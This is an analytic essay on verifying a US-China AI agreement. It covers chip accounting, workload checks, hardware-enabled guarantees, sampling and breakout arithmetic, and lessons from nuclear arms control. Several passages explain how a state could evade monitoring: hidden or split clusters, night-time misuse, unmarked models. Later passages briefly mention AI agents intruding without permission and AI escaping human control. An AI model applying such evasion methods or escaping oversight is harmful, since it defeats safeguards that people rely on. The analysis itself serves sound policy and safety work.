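Coe and Vaynman find that without the trade-off, a deal is always possible, even if a cheater could quickly gain a decisive weapon and its victim could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, the victim would learn of the breach at once and react just as it would have without a deal. This partly answers those who reject any AI agreement for fear of breakout, in which a state breaks the agreement and gains a decisive lead before others can respond. But the victim must have kept its ability to respond. A victim that had closed its own AI projects under the agreement would be worse off than if it had never signed.

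The historical evidence for the trade-off is good, though Coe and Vaynman chose the cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question his Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting a coup. Iraq kept obstructing such visits even after suspending its weapons programmes, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt.

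Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because spies could easily find a ship that took years to build in an open dockyard. They never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Inspectors would have had to visit factories and depots to check such limits, and the British Admiralty feared they would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

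### The dead zone

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why verification is especially hard for AI. They classify technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widespread they are in the armed forces and the economy.

| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to verification | Warships and aircraft: possible with limited access |
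| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: possible with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and AI: the "dead zone" |

In the dead zone, military and civilian systems look the same, so inspectors need deep access to tell them apart, but that access exposes secrets across the economy and the armed forces. Inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's army, whereas examining an AI model's algorithms and training data may reveal how the country plans its logistics, defends its networks and makes its money. Vaynman and Volpe therefore think that an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, would fail.

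Their argument is strongest against rules about how states may use AI. It is weaker against rules about the largest data centres, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Hospitals and armies use the same chips, but a broad enough rule would not require inspectors to distinguish between those uses. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made limits on armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, if they had been willing to accept the losses. Similarly, a cap on every large training run would mean inspectors did not have to determine what a model was for, but both countries would also give up the civilian benefits of the runs it prevented.

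Vaynman and Volpe would instead make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Governments could require it to run on separate chips and networks, or to carry a digital mark that civilian systems lack. They point out that in the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites, while the space rockets stayed above ground. The superpowers made this change to protect the missiles, but it also made the two easy to tell apart.

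A state that wants to cheat could leave the mark off its models. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make deception more difficult, as when Iran's acceptance of nuclear safeguards made its later secret work harder to hide. The comparison makes their proposal look stronger than it is, because a secret enrichment plant takes years to build, while an unmarked copy of a model can be made in minutes. Separate hardware would be more useful than a mark because inspectors could at least count it.

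### Which rule to check

An agreement might cap the number of chips a country owns, limit the size of training runs, or require safety tests before a company releases a model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the job of checking such rules into four tasks:

1. Show that the declared models and their outputs came from the declared work.
2. Show that those models have the required properties, such as passing a test.
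3. Show that known data centres did no other work.
4. Show that there are no hidden data centres or large hidden collections of chips.

A cap on chips requires only counting them and carrying out the fourth task. A limit on training runs also requires knowing what the chips are doing. A testing rule requires all four tasks and a test that both countries trust, which is a serious difficulty while the science of testing models is young. Restricting research is probably hardest, because a few people can work on an algorithm with little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Different mechanisms target secret projects, declared organisations, declared chips and the general spread of the technology.

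The easiest rule to check may not reduce the danger. Baker and colleagues warn that proof that a model used less than a certain amount of computation does not show whether the limit was sensible.

### What evidence would show a breach

| Method | What it can show | Readiness at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | Large sites, heat, power use, unusual purchases | In use for other purposes | Small or disguised sites |
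| Chip accounting | How many chips exist and where they should be | Partly ready | Chips that escaped the first count |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready once states agree | Says little about what the chips compute |
| Workload checks | Whether declared work explains the chips' activity | Research stage | Needs equipment that both sides trust |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | What a chip did, or where it is | Basic features on sale, versions fit for a treaty still to come | Tampering and hidden flaws |
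| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Ready | Loyalty and fear |

*Readiness is a rough judgement. States have no AI agreement on which to try these methods.*

**National intelligence** needs no permission from the other side. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) includes satellite and infrared images, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records under this heading. Each has a weakness, since a state can build underground, put a data centre beside a power station whose heat hides it, use older chips, or buy through shell companies. Intercepting internet traffic is of limited help because, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the distinctive traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, and the operator can cut the cluster off from outside networks.

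**Chip accounting** follows chips from the factory to the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends it rather than searching for secret data centres, because the supply chain is narrow and companies are learning to train one model across several sites. It cannot account for chips that a state hid before the counting began, and it gets harder as more countries make their own chips.

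Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras as soon as governments let them in. They could also restrict what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips in sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger amount of data needed to train a big model across many sets. Inspectors would only have to check the cables, without looking at any code.

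**Workload checks** test whether a data centre did what its owner says. The owner keeps a record of every job, and a verifier reruns some of the jobs to see whether the results match. To protect secrets, the reruns have to happen on computers that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes an alternative in which the verifier records a hash of all data that enters or leaves the building. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change, but does not reveal them. If the verifier asks later, the owner has to show that the declared jobs match the recorded hashes. This method does not cover chips in another building.

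Records of chip use have to be nearly complete. If a country with a million H100-class chips (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) accounts for 95 per cent of their use, the other 5 per cent is equivalent to 50,000 chips running all year. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than enough for a very large secret training run.

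**Hardware-enabled mechanisms** put the check in the chip itself or in a device beside it. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that could let code approved by both sides run without exposing either side's data. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could resist a determined state.

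A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), adds a secure processor that can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. A rival would suspect a back door in the secure processor. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that each bloc supply its own secure processor, and that the device lock down if the two processors' outputs differ. The blocs could also put one enclosure inside another. This would cost more, and the part that compares the two processors would still need protection.

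**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal what instruments miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data centre involves many people besides researchers, such as hardware sellers and the technicians who maintain the cooling. If 500 people know about a breach and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the probability that someone reports it is 99 per cent. If fear reduces each person's chance to 0.1 per cent, that probability falls to 39 per cent. In practice, their decisions are not independent, because the same threat can silence all of them. Insiders can be valuable, but inspectors can hardly count on one coming forward. They learned of parts of Iraq's weapons programmes only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

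The United States might find this method less useful than China would. American employees can talk to journalists and change employers much more easily than Chinese ones, so Beijing would probably learn more than Washington would without a treaty. During the Cold War, a similar difference in openness led Washington to ask for inspections and Moscow to resist them.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors can monitor a huge number of declared chips affordably by checking a random sample. If a country misuses 1 per cent of its declared chips, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all properly used is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Checking 300 chips therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The required sample is practically the same size whether the country has 100,000 chips or ten million.

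| Share of chips misused | Number misused out of a million | Chance that checking 300 finds at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |

*Calculated on the assumption that every check is random and always recognises misuse.*

These assumptions are hard to meet. If each check recognises misuse only half the time, the 95 per cent falls to 78. A country that can predict which chips the inspectors will choose can use those only for permitted work. It could also misuse chips only at night, so the inspectors need a reliable log of each chip's past activity as well as a check of its current activity.

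False alarms matter just as much. If a check wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent chips, an honest country that submits 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A government that treated every alarm as a breach would soon accuse an innocent rival. The parties need either a much more accurate test or an agreed way to retest flagged chips before anybody announces the result.

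Aarne and Petrie apply the same idea to the factory, suggesting that one in every 1,000 finished devices be tested in great detail. If a saboteur slipped in 1,000 tampered devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. It would almost never catch a saboteur who tampered with only one device, and they note that one might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system. Sampling therefore suits rules that a state can break only with thousands of chips.

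### Who sees the evidence

Inspections reveal the fewest secrets when inspectors learn only whether the other side has complied. In the early 1980s, during negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), the United States proposed broader inspections, anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have studied stealth technology and other industrial secrets.

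Agreement became possible after Washington narrowed its request to close monitoring of one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the Americans knew the Soviets could still hide some violations but judged the remaining risk acceptable. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

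Restricting external connections or recording hashes could give inspectors of AI a similarly narrow answer. The parallel is imperfect because nobody knows which measurement distinguishes a dangerous AI model from a harmless one, whereas engineers knew which physical features distinguished a banned missile.

An international body could also receive the evidence and tell governments only whether a country had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to report any breach and keep everything else secret, and Beijing could reasonably cite Iraq's experience with UN inspectors as grounds for doubt. In nuclear verification, national intelligence agencies pass tips to the IAEA, whose inspectors investigate suspicious sites. This helps countries without good satellites, but an agency may withhold its best evidence to protect a source.

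Governments can also reduce the trade-off by keeping military secrets away from the sites that inspectors visit. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, where inspectors could have learned about possible targets. If the United States and China kept large training runs and military work in different data centres, inspectors could visit the training sites without learning much about either country's military. Companies would still worry about theft, and would need compensation or a legal obligation before they let inspectors in.

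A verifier that can also switch chips off has far more power than one that can only observe. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Otherwise, Chinese leaders could reasonably see an American-designed device as a weapon inside their own data centres.

### How soon they need it

A breach matters most if the cheat can finish before anyone notices. Suppose a state hides 100,000 H100-class chips, each able to perform 10^15 floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, and achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice. It wants to do a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 50 times the figure that Wasil and colleagues give for the most powerful models of 2024. The time required is

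5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12.5 million seconds

or about 145 days. With 10,000 chips, the run would take about four years.

Better algorithms shorten both times. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the same result needs only a third as much computing a year later:

| Start of the run | Computing needed | With 100,000 chips | With 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 4 years |
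| In 1 year | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 48 days | 16 months |
| In 2 years | 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 16 days | 5 months |
| In 3 years | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 days | 54 days |

*Illustrative calculation. It assumes that the state can use the best algorithms available when it starts.*

The owner of the smaller cluster would finish sooner if it waited 16 months and then trained for 11, taking 27 months in total instead of 48. An agreement with a fixed limit on computing would therefore weaken every year, and its inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

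Smaller clusters are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 H100-class chips use about 10 megawatts. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that level, probably an undercount because data on China and on companies' own facilities are incomplete. Some 10,000 to 30,000 data centres use more than 0.1 megawatts. At the smaller sizes, analysts also have to rule out hospitals, cold stores and large hotels. A state could also divide 100,000 chips, which at that rate would use about 100 megawatts, among 20 sites of about 5 megawatts, if it could connect them well enough to train one model.

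The chance of detecting a cluster before its training run finishes is easy to estimate. Suppose intelligence agencies have a 10 per cent chance each month of finding the large cluster and a 3 per cent chance of finding the small one. If the run starts now, they have a 39 per cent chance of finding the large cluster before the run finishes and a 76 per cent chance of finding the small one, because the small cluster takes much longer to finish. If the run starts in two years, the chances fall to 5 per cent for the large cluster and 15 per cent for the small one.

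A cheating state would first have to collect the chips and build a facility to house them, which gives the other side more time. But a state that had hidden chips and a facility before signing could start at once. The calculation also covers only training. A state that already had a powerful model could run it on hidden chips immediately, and might need far fewer than it would for training.

Inspectors therefore have to work faster as algorithms improve. Annual visits would be too infrequent even for the 145-day run. Cameras and automatic logs would work much better at declared sites. Finding hidden chips would depend mainly on having tracked them before they disappeared. Early warning is also useful only if the other side can act on it, which depends on what response the agreement provides for a breach.

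### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspections worked better than many sceptics of arms control assume. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures by the strongest verification systems in treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests. These systems caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. Weaker systems did fail. Before 1991, for example, the IAEA concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq came close to a bomb using undeclared ones. The lack of known failures by the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a breach that stayed hidden would not appear in the record.

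New START, the American-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The two governments exchanged data on the number, type and location of their weapons and could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector could ask to see the front of a missile and count the covered warheads without learning how they worked.

| | INF and New START | A limit on AI training |
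|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Hundreds or thousands of weapons | Possibly millions of chips |
| Civilian use of the same object | Practically none | Most of its use |
| What satellites can show | Silos, submarines and large bases | Large data centres, but not their work |
| What a small breach achieves | Little, against a large arsenal | Possibly a copy of a powerful model |
| Owner | Armed forces | Mostly companies |

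*A comparison based on the arguments above.*

Baker thinks preparation could reduce most of the difficulties of verifying AI agreements to ones governments have managed before. For example, states have disclosed the locations of nuclear plants and even nuclear weapon bases, so disclosing the location of a data centre should not be impossible. His optimism depends on engineers inventing a private, secure and affordable way to check chips. If they fail, the comparison with nuclear arms control favours the pessimists, because no nuclear treaty required inspectors to verify what millions of identical commercial objects were doing.

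Good inspections did not prevent these treaties from ending. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later found that Russia had developed a banned missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. HCSS (2024), a Dutch think tank, describes the withdrawal as part of a wider decline of arms control. Both sides stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war against Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

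For almost six years, the United States and Russia had to judge each other's compliance without inspectors, though they could still watch silos, submarines and bomber bases with satellites. If the United States and China stopped inspecting each other's data centres, satellites would show that the buildings were still there and drawing power, but not whether the chips inside were training a banned model.

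According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control between enemies possible. If so, the chance to negotiate may come at short notice, and governments would do well to have a verification plan ready.

### How long preparation would take

The surveys broadly agree on which verification methods are ready. Scher and Thiergart think that physical inspections could begin immediately, while most other methods need years of research. They think engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence gathering to provide some assurance with little preparation. For chips, network devices and power sensors, they list the problems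 engineers have to solve but do not estimate when they will be solved.

They disagree more about how well verification could work. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, each able to verify compliance on its own. They found a plausible solution to every problem they identified. That is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a device that has survived years of attacks by a hostile intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart, who also consider verification against a determined state, expect checks on large training runs to remain difficult, partly because better algorithms and distributed training keep changing what inspectors have to look for.

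Scher and Thiergart wrote two years ago, and in June 2026 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* still described AI verification as a recently emerged research agenda. A government should not plan on having treaty-grade chips next year unless its own experts have been given a working device to attack.

Access can partly replace technology, as Scher and Thiergart stress. If secure chips do not exist, inspectors can visit more often, install more cameras and ask to see more code. But greater access worsens the transparency-security trade-off, so an agreement made in a hurry would need more trust than one made after ten years of preparation. If AGI arrives in 2027, as Brundage's forecast suggests, negotiators will have to rely mainly on counting chips, visiting sites and talking to people, whereas by the late 2030s they may have tested hardware that can check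 a narrow claim and reveal little else.

Governments can shorten the wait by starting with limited inspections. Baker notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors before they covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of the long-range ones they cared about more. The United States and China could try out chip counts and workload checks at a few commercial data centres that hold no military secrets. A failed trial would do little harm, and the two governments could fix the problems it revealed before they had to rely on the checks.

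## Writing an agreement that holds

Whether an agreement is worth signing depends on what it limits, who takes part, whose lead it preserves, how the parties share the benefits of AI, what happens to a party that cheats, and how a party may leave. Inspectors can tell a government that its rival has broken an agreement, but they cannot make up for bad terms. Bad terms can even add to the fear. If a limit on AI expires on a known date and one country is likely to pull ahead afterwards, the other has a reason to attack before that date.

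### What Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one area. A five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines.

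The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054. Washington could accept this because it had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, and the agreement covered neither. This omission made the deal possible but also weakened it. The Soviet Union soon put several warheads on its own missiles, and both arsenals grew by thousands of warheads during the 1970s. A cap on the size of AI training runs could similarly lead laboratories to put more effort into better algorithms or into running finished models on more chips.

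The United States and the Soviet Union monitored compliance with the ABM Treaty without inspectors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide forbidden work from them, and a joint commission discussed suspicions in private. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years, then admitted it and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States could safely stay in the treaty during the dispute because a single radar fell far short of a national missile defence.

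Neither SALT II nor the ABM Treaty ended because of a secret breach. The SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal ceilings. The Soviet Union then invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate never voted on the treaty. Both countries roughly kept to it until 1986, when Ronald Reagan dropped it, citing Soviet violations. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001 because he wanted a defence against missiles from countries such as North Korea, and the treaty ended six months later. Russia called this a mistake but did little at the time. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon and other new weapons as his response.

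### Whose lead a limit preserves

A limit worded identically for both countries can still favour one of them. Suppose that Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, the average Epoch AI found, and that both countries keep their present pace until they reach the limit.

| Limit | The leader | The follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop where they are | Keeps its lead for good | Stays behind for good |
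| Both may reach the leader's present level | Loses its lead within 7 months | Catches up, then stops |
| Both may reach the level the leader will have in a year | Keeps its lead for a year, then loses it | Catches up after 19 months |

*Illustrative calculation.*

A limit at the leader's present level reassures the follower most, but the leader gives up its lead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at MIRI published in November 2025, lists the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep this lead, so Washington would want something in return.

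The 1972 deal suggests trading unequal concessions. China might accept fewer chips for training if the United States relaxed its export controls on chips for running finished models. But a chip that runs a model can often train one as well, so this concession would also make cheating easier. Nuclear diplomats have faced the same problem. Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974. Selling access to a model is safer for the leader than selling chips, though the follower then has to worry about losing that access.

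An agreement between two countries also has to account for the others. The MIRI researchers estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, the next country would probably take a couple of years. They would bring in other states by offering security and computing for permitted uses, and would impose sanctions where offers fail. Each new member closes one route around the limits but adds another government that may want to renegotiate them. Their draft deals with this by giving control to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China.

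### Breakout

Whether a breakout succeeds depends on timing. Let d be the time the other parties need to detect the breach, r the time they then need to confirm it, decide and act, and g the time until the cheat's gain becomes decisive. The agreement protects them only if

d + r < g

A hidden cluster of 100,000 advanced chips might take 145 days to train a very powerful model. If the other parties to the agreement notice after 60 days and spend 45 more retesting the evidence and arguing about it, they have 40 days left to stop the run. If better algorithms cut the run to 16 days, the model is finished before they notice.

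A party that cheats and finishes a model may not gain a decisive advantage immediately. It could use the model for cyberattacks within weeks, but would still need years to build a missile defence. An agreement might therefore protect the other parties well against a missile defence but hardly at all against cyberattacks. Negotiators must specify which gain they fear before anyone can work out how quickly inspectors need to detect cheating.

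The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran explicitly designed its limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. They chose limits on centrifuges and uranium that would stretch it from two or three months to about a year. Similarly, the ABM Treaty restricted the big radars that guide interceptors, because factories could make interceptors fairly quickly, while the radars took years to build and satellites could see them. For AI, the parts that are slow to build and easy to see are chip factories and large data centres.

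The victim of a breach can also respond by restarting its own programme. The cheat's head start is then

H = d + r + (v − c)

where v and c are the times that the victim and the cheat need to build the forbidden system once they begin. If detection takes two months, a decision takes one, and both countries need the same time to build, the head start is three months. That is less than the lead American laboratories probably have over Chinese ones now. But if the victim has closed its laboratories and needs a year longer than the cheat, the head start is 15 months. Speed also matters, since a three-month head start contains far more progress if AI systems do the research.

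A cautious government would therefore want to keep the ability to restart quickly. But if every government keeps that ability, every government can also break out of the agreement quickly. Thomas Schelling warned in 2009 that a world without nuclear weapons would be full of countries with plans to rebuild them quickly, each afraid of being second in a crisis. The best compromise for AI is probably for both sides to keep their research teams and buildings but put the chips under joint monitoring, so that neither can restart without the other noticing immediately.

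### Punishment and exit

Large powers can punish small ones with sanctions, but nobody can fine the United States or China. If one of them breaks an agreement, the other can only take back what it gave. The obvious response is to end the agreement, but that is so drastic for a small breach that the victim may do nothing. An agreement therefore needs milder responses, such as extra inspections, a temporary loss of access to shared technology, or permission for the victim to exceed the same limit by the same amount.

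The MIRI draft allows sanctions and visa bans and, if those fail, action to disrupt a dangerous project. This might work against a small country, but between the United States and China it would amount to the sabotage that supporters of MAIM propose, with the same risk of escalation. The treaty would still help a little, because both governments would already have agreed on what counts as a breach, and the victim could expect more support from other countries.

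A party can also leave openly. The ABM Treaty required a withdrawing country to give six months' notice and state the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. Six months was short compared with the time needed to build a missile defence, but it is about as long as the present lead in AI. The country that leaves gains no head start if inspectors stay and the limits remain in force until the last day, but it may gain all six months if inspectors have to go when the notice arrives. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and announced the next month that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

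A Chinese negotiator would probably worry more that American politics would lead the United States to quit the agreement than that it would cheat in secret. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with its limits. A Senate-approved treaty is somewhat harder for a president to abandon, but George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty without asking the Senate.

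### Four designs compared

Proposals for AI range from a telephone line to chips that refuse forbidden work.

| | Crisis channel | "AI cartel" | Verified halt | Limits in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Nothing | How members build and mark military AI | Large training runs and some research | Whatever rules the parties put on the chips |
| Who takes part | The United States and China | Leading states and companies | The United States and China, then nearly everyone | All countries with many AI chips |
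| Effect on the lead | None | Small | The leader gives it up | Depends on the rules |
| Shared benefits | Fewer false alarms | Government contracts and access to markets | Continued use of present AI | Fewer inspections and more permitted uses |
| Response to a breach | Loss of trust | Exclusion | Sanctions, then disruption | The chip reports or refuses the work |
| Exit | Stop answering | Leave and lose the market | Give notice and restart | Replace the chips, which takes years |
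| Gain from a secret breach | Small | Moderate | Very large | Very large, if the hardware fails |

*Rough judgements where the proposals leave a term open.*

#### Crisis channels and notification

A crisis channel lets a government warn its rival that an AI system has got out of control, so that the rival does not mistake the damage for an attack. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several experts' ideas about how this might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into computers in the other country without permission. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.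 His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks that anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

A government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident, so a denial through the channel is worth very little without evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of innocent governments would hand over the AI agent's logs, but only 20 per cent of guilty ones would, because they would have to forge them. A victim who thought an attack and an accident equally likely should then put the chance of an attack at 20 per cent after receiving the logs. The two countries therefore have good reason to agree in advance on what such logs should contain. Triolo adds that the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

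A channel also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Nor does a channel reduce a government's fear of what its rival will do with a lasting lead. Its supporters can fairly reply that it costs little, and that participants in RAND's exercise about a cyberattack of unknown origin badly needed a quick way to find out whether China was responsible.

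#### An "AI cartel"

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" to make military AI easy to tell from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form a selective group that sets standards for this and excludes anyone who ignores them. The standards could also cover safety procedures.

They argue that companies would join out of self-interest. A member could charge governments more for a certified product, keep access to rich markets, and get state help with the cost of compliance. Relying on these incentives is more realistic than expecting companies to volunteer, and it does not require every country to agree before anyone starts.

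The incentives are weakest between the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. A Chinese company loses little by being outside an American market that Washington is already closing to it. Reuters reported that Bessent told CNBC Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to build its own. Vaynman and Volpe could answer that rivals still share an interest in telling military systems from civilian ones. The two countries could enforce the same standard separately, each on its own companies. That might prevent some mistaken attacks on civilian data centres, but it would not reassure a government that fears a rival's AI because it knows the AI is military.

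#### A verified halt

The MIRI draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, but let people keep using the AI they have. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the cap would rule out another training run of that size.

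Any group of more than 16 H100-class chips would have to be in a monitored building. This limit fits the thresholds well because 16 chips, each running at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. A cheat who connected 100 such groups would reach 10^24 in about 18 days, so inspectors would still have to look for small groups working together.

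Better algorithms would weaken the cap even if nobody cheated. If efficiency tripled every year, then two years from now 16 chips could train a model that matches today's 10^24 FLOP model in about seven months. The draft therefore also restricts research on frontier AI and on anything that would make chips harder to monitor. It sets low thresholds because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous system would need, and it lets the parties change them later.

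A halt addresses the preventive motive more directly than a crisis channel or a cartel does, because while it lasts neither country has to fear that the other will soon pull ahead. But it also makes a secret breach far more valuable, because everyone else has stopped. Breakout might get faster each year, since scientists would continue to learn things outside the banned fields and chips could improve. When the halt ended, the race would resume, and both countries would be afraid.

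The MIRI researchers reply that the alternative is worse. They worry mainly about AI escaping human control, and argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify much stricter rules than today's. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat, since winning the race could kill its own people, but the argument would do little to persuade a government that worries only about its rival. The researchers accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and describe a series of smaller steps that could lead to it.

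#### Limits in hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), the secure devices that Aarne and Petrie propose attaching to AI chips, could support two kinds of agreement. In one, the device only proves what the chip has done, and governments decide how to respond. In the other, it automatically enforces shared rules, which the parties can change by sending cryptographically signed updates. The rules could limit training, require safety measures or keep the two countries' computing power in a fixed ratio.

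Automatic enforcement is attractive because a chip that blocks forbidden work leaves almost no delay in detecting a violation or responding to it. It also makes leaving the agreement slow and visible, since a country would have to replace a large share of its chips. Of the four designs, it comes closest to a promise that a stronger state cannot easily take back.

Whoever controls the updates, however, could cripple the other side's economy or armed forces. The obvious safeguard is to require both governments to sign every update, but they may disagree. If the rules lapse unless both renew them, either government can end the agreement by doing nothing. If the old rules stay in force, an outdated or mistaken limit could bind both countries for years. I expect governments to insist on rules that lapse, at least at first, which gives up much of the commitment that made the idea appealing.

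The more immediate difficulty is that no device good enough for a treaty is ready, while millions of AI chips without one already exist. A country that makes its own chips could also produce some without the device. Supporters can reply that old chips lose value as better ones replace them, and that inspectors could watch the factories. That reply is reasonable if AGI is ten years away, but it doesn't much help leaders who expect AGI in 2027 or 2028.

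### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Everything the two governments have agreed on so far is at the modest end of this range. Their officials held their first meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай* reports that they exchanged views on technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

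The statement on nuclear weapons is narrow, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want. Neither lets the other examine its nuclear command systems, so each has to take the other's word. The statement might still matter inside each government, because an officer who opposed automating a launch decision could point to the president's promise.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good argument in Washington, but a Chinese official could read it as a reason to say less in the talks.

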